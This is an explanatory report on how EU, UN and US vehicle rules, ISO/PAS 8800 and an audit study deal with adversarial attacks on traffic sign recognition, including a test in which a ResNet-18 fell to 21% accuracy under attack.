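Training and testing a network with dirty signs may help it read signs with tape or graffiti on them, but it could pass those tests and still fail under a faint, calculated attack.

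ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish before a full standard is agreed. To follow it, a manufacturer has to set safety requirements for the AI system, control the data used to train and test it, and make an assurance argument, which is a structured, evidence-backed case that the system is safe enough. For a sign reader, the evidence could include accuracy under attack or a certified radius. The specification does not set a pass mark for altered signs, so the manufacturer has to justify the limits it chooses.

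### Speed assistance in the EU

The EU has required intelligent speed assistance in new types of car since July 2022 and in every new car since July 2024. The system can get the speed limit from a camera, a map or both. When the car exceeds the limit, the system may warn the driver with a sound, a vibration or pressure from the accelerator pedal, or it may slow the car.

The detailed rules include a test drive on public roads, in which the system must determine the correct speed limit over at least 90% of the total distance. It can therefore be wrong for 10 km of a 100 km drive and still pass. The drive tests reliability on ordinary signs and includes no attacks. The requirement covers only speed limits, so a car can comply without reading stop signs.

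Drivers can always override the system by pressing the accelerator harder. They can also switch it off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. If an attacker makes a 30 sign read as 80, a system that only warns will fail to warn a speeding driver, and the driver remains responsible for the car's speed. If the false limit is lower than the real one, the driver can ignore it.

### What the EU AI Act adds for cars

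Article 15 of the EU AI Act is one of the few legal provisions that mention adversarial examples. Where appropriate, high-risk AI systems must have measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". An altered traffic sign fits that description well, whether or not people can see the change.

However, Article 15 does not apply directly to type-approved cars. Vehicle approval, like aviation, keeps its own rules under the Act, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in these areas. But the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. Those rules could require car manufacturers to protect against adversarial examples.

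The Commission's November 2025 proposal, which led to the 2026 amendments, kept this arrangement for vehicles. It also proposed later dates for the high-risk duties, but a delay changes little for traffic sign recognition systems because those duties do not directly apply to them.

### Automated driving systems

For fully automated vehicles, European Union rules also require manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant traffic situations.

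The UN's forum for vehicle rules approved two matching texts in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One is a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It is not yet in force and cannot take effect before late January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

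Both texts rely mainly on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules depend more on this argument, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict pass/fail tests.

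According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security company AUTOCRYPT, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and must prevent harm that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A competent driver would stop at a faintly altered stop sign, so a car that drove past it would not meet the first requirement. Each published demonstration on a real car makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that such an attack is too unlikely to be reasonably foreseeable.

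The United States does not require vehicles to be approved before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, none of which tests how a car reads traffic signs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes voluntary advice on cybersecurity and can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk. It could in principle treat an easily fooled sign reader as such a defect, even without a specific rule on altered signs.

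In January 2026, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments on the draft global regulation, including its possible conflicts with US standards and effects on innovation. The United States takes part in the agreement behind the regulation, but the regulation does not automatically become US law. NHTSA would have to adopt all or part of it through its own process, or explain why it could not.

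Other federal work in 2026 points towards fewer requirements. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA asked which existing standards no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose. NHTSA is also seeking to renew a shortened version of its incident reporting for automated vehicles and advanced driver assistance, although crash reports rarely show how a network classified a sign.

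### The missing numerical test

No vehicle rule in force in the EU or the United States appears to set a numerical test of how well sign recognition withstands altered signs. Such a test might require a minimum accuracy at a given perturbation budget, or limit the share of drives on which a printed attack succeeds.

As part of a German project to try out an audit, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues proposed 50 requirements in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, because Regulation 155 and the main ISO standards of the time had no specific rules for AI. The group included staff from BSI, the car parts supplier ZF and a testing company. One requirement is that performance must stay within an allowed worst-case error. The auditor chooses and justifies the worst case and the pass mark, then runs the test and gives a verdict.

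The researchers tested ResNet-18, trained on GTSRB, with a pass mark of more than 90% accuracy. The network failed in simulated heavy rain, where it classified 79% of 2,580 images correctly, and under a projected gradient descent attack, where its accuracy was 21%. The researchers chose the 90% threshold only as an example, and no authority has adopted it.

The 21% is hard to interpret because the researchers give a perturbation budget of 0.3 but not the measure or the pixel scale. If it is an L-infinity limit on values from 0 to 1, it allows changes of about 76 steps out of 255, which anyone would notice. If it is an L2 limit on the same scale, it allows only about 1.4 steps per value when spread across a 32-by-32 colour image. A legal test would have to specify the measure and the scale, or two laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on the same network.

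Alagarswamy and colleagues consider physical attacks the greater threat and testing against them more important. Regulators would also have to decide whether such a test scores a car on a whole set of altered signs or on each sign separately. A car could read 90% of the set correctly and still misread one of the remaining signs on every drive, and an attacker at a single junction needs only one such sign.
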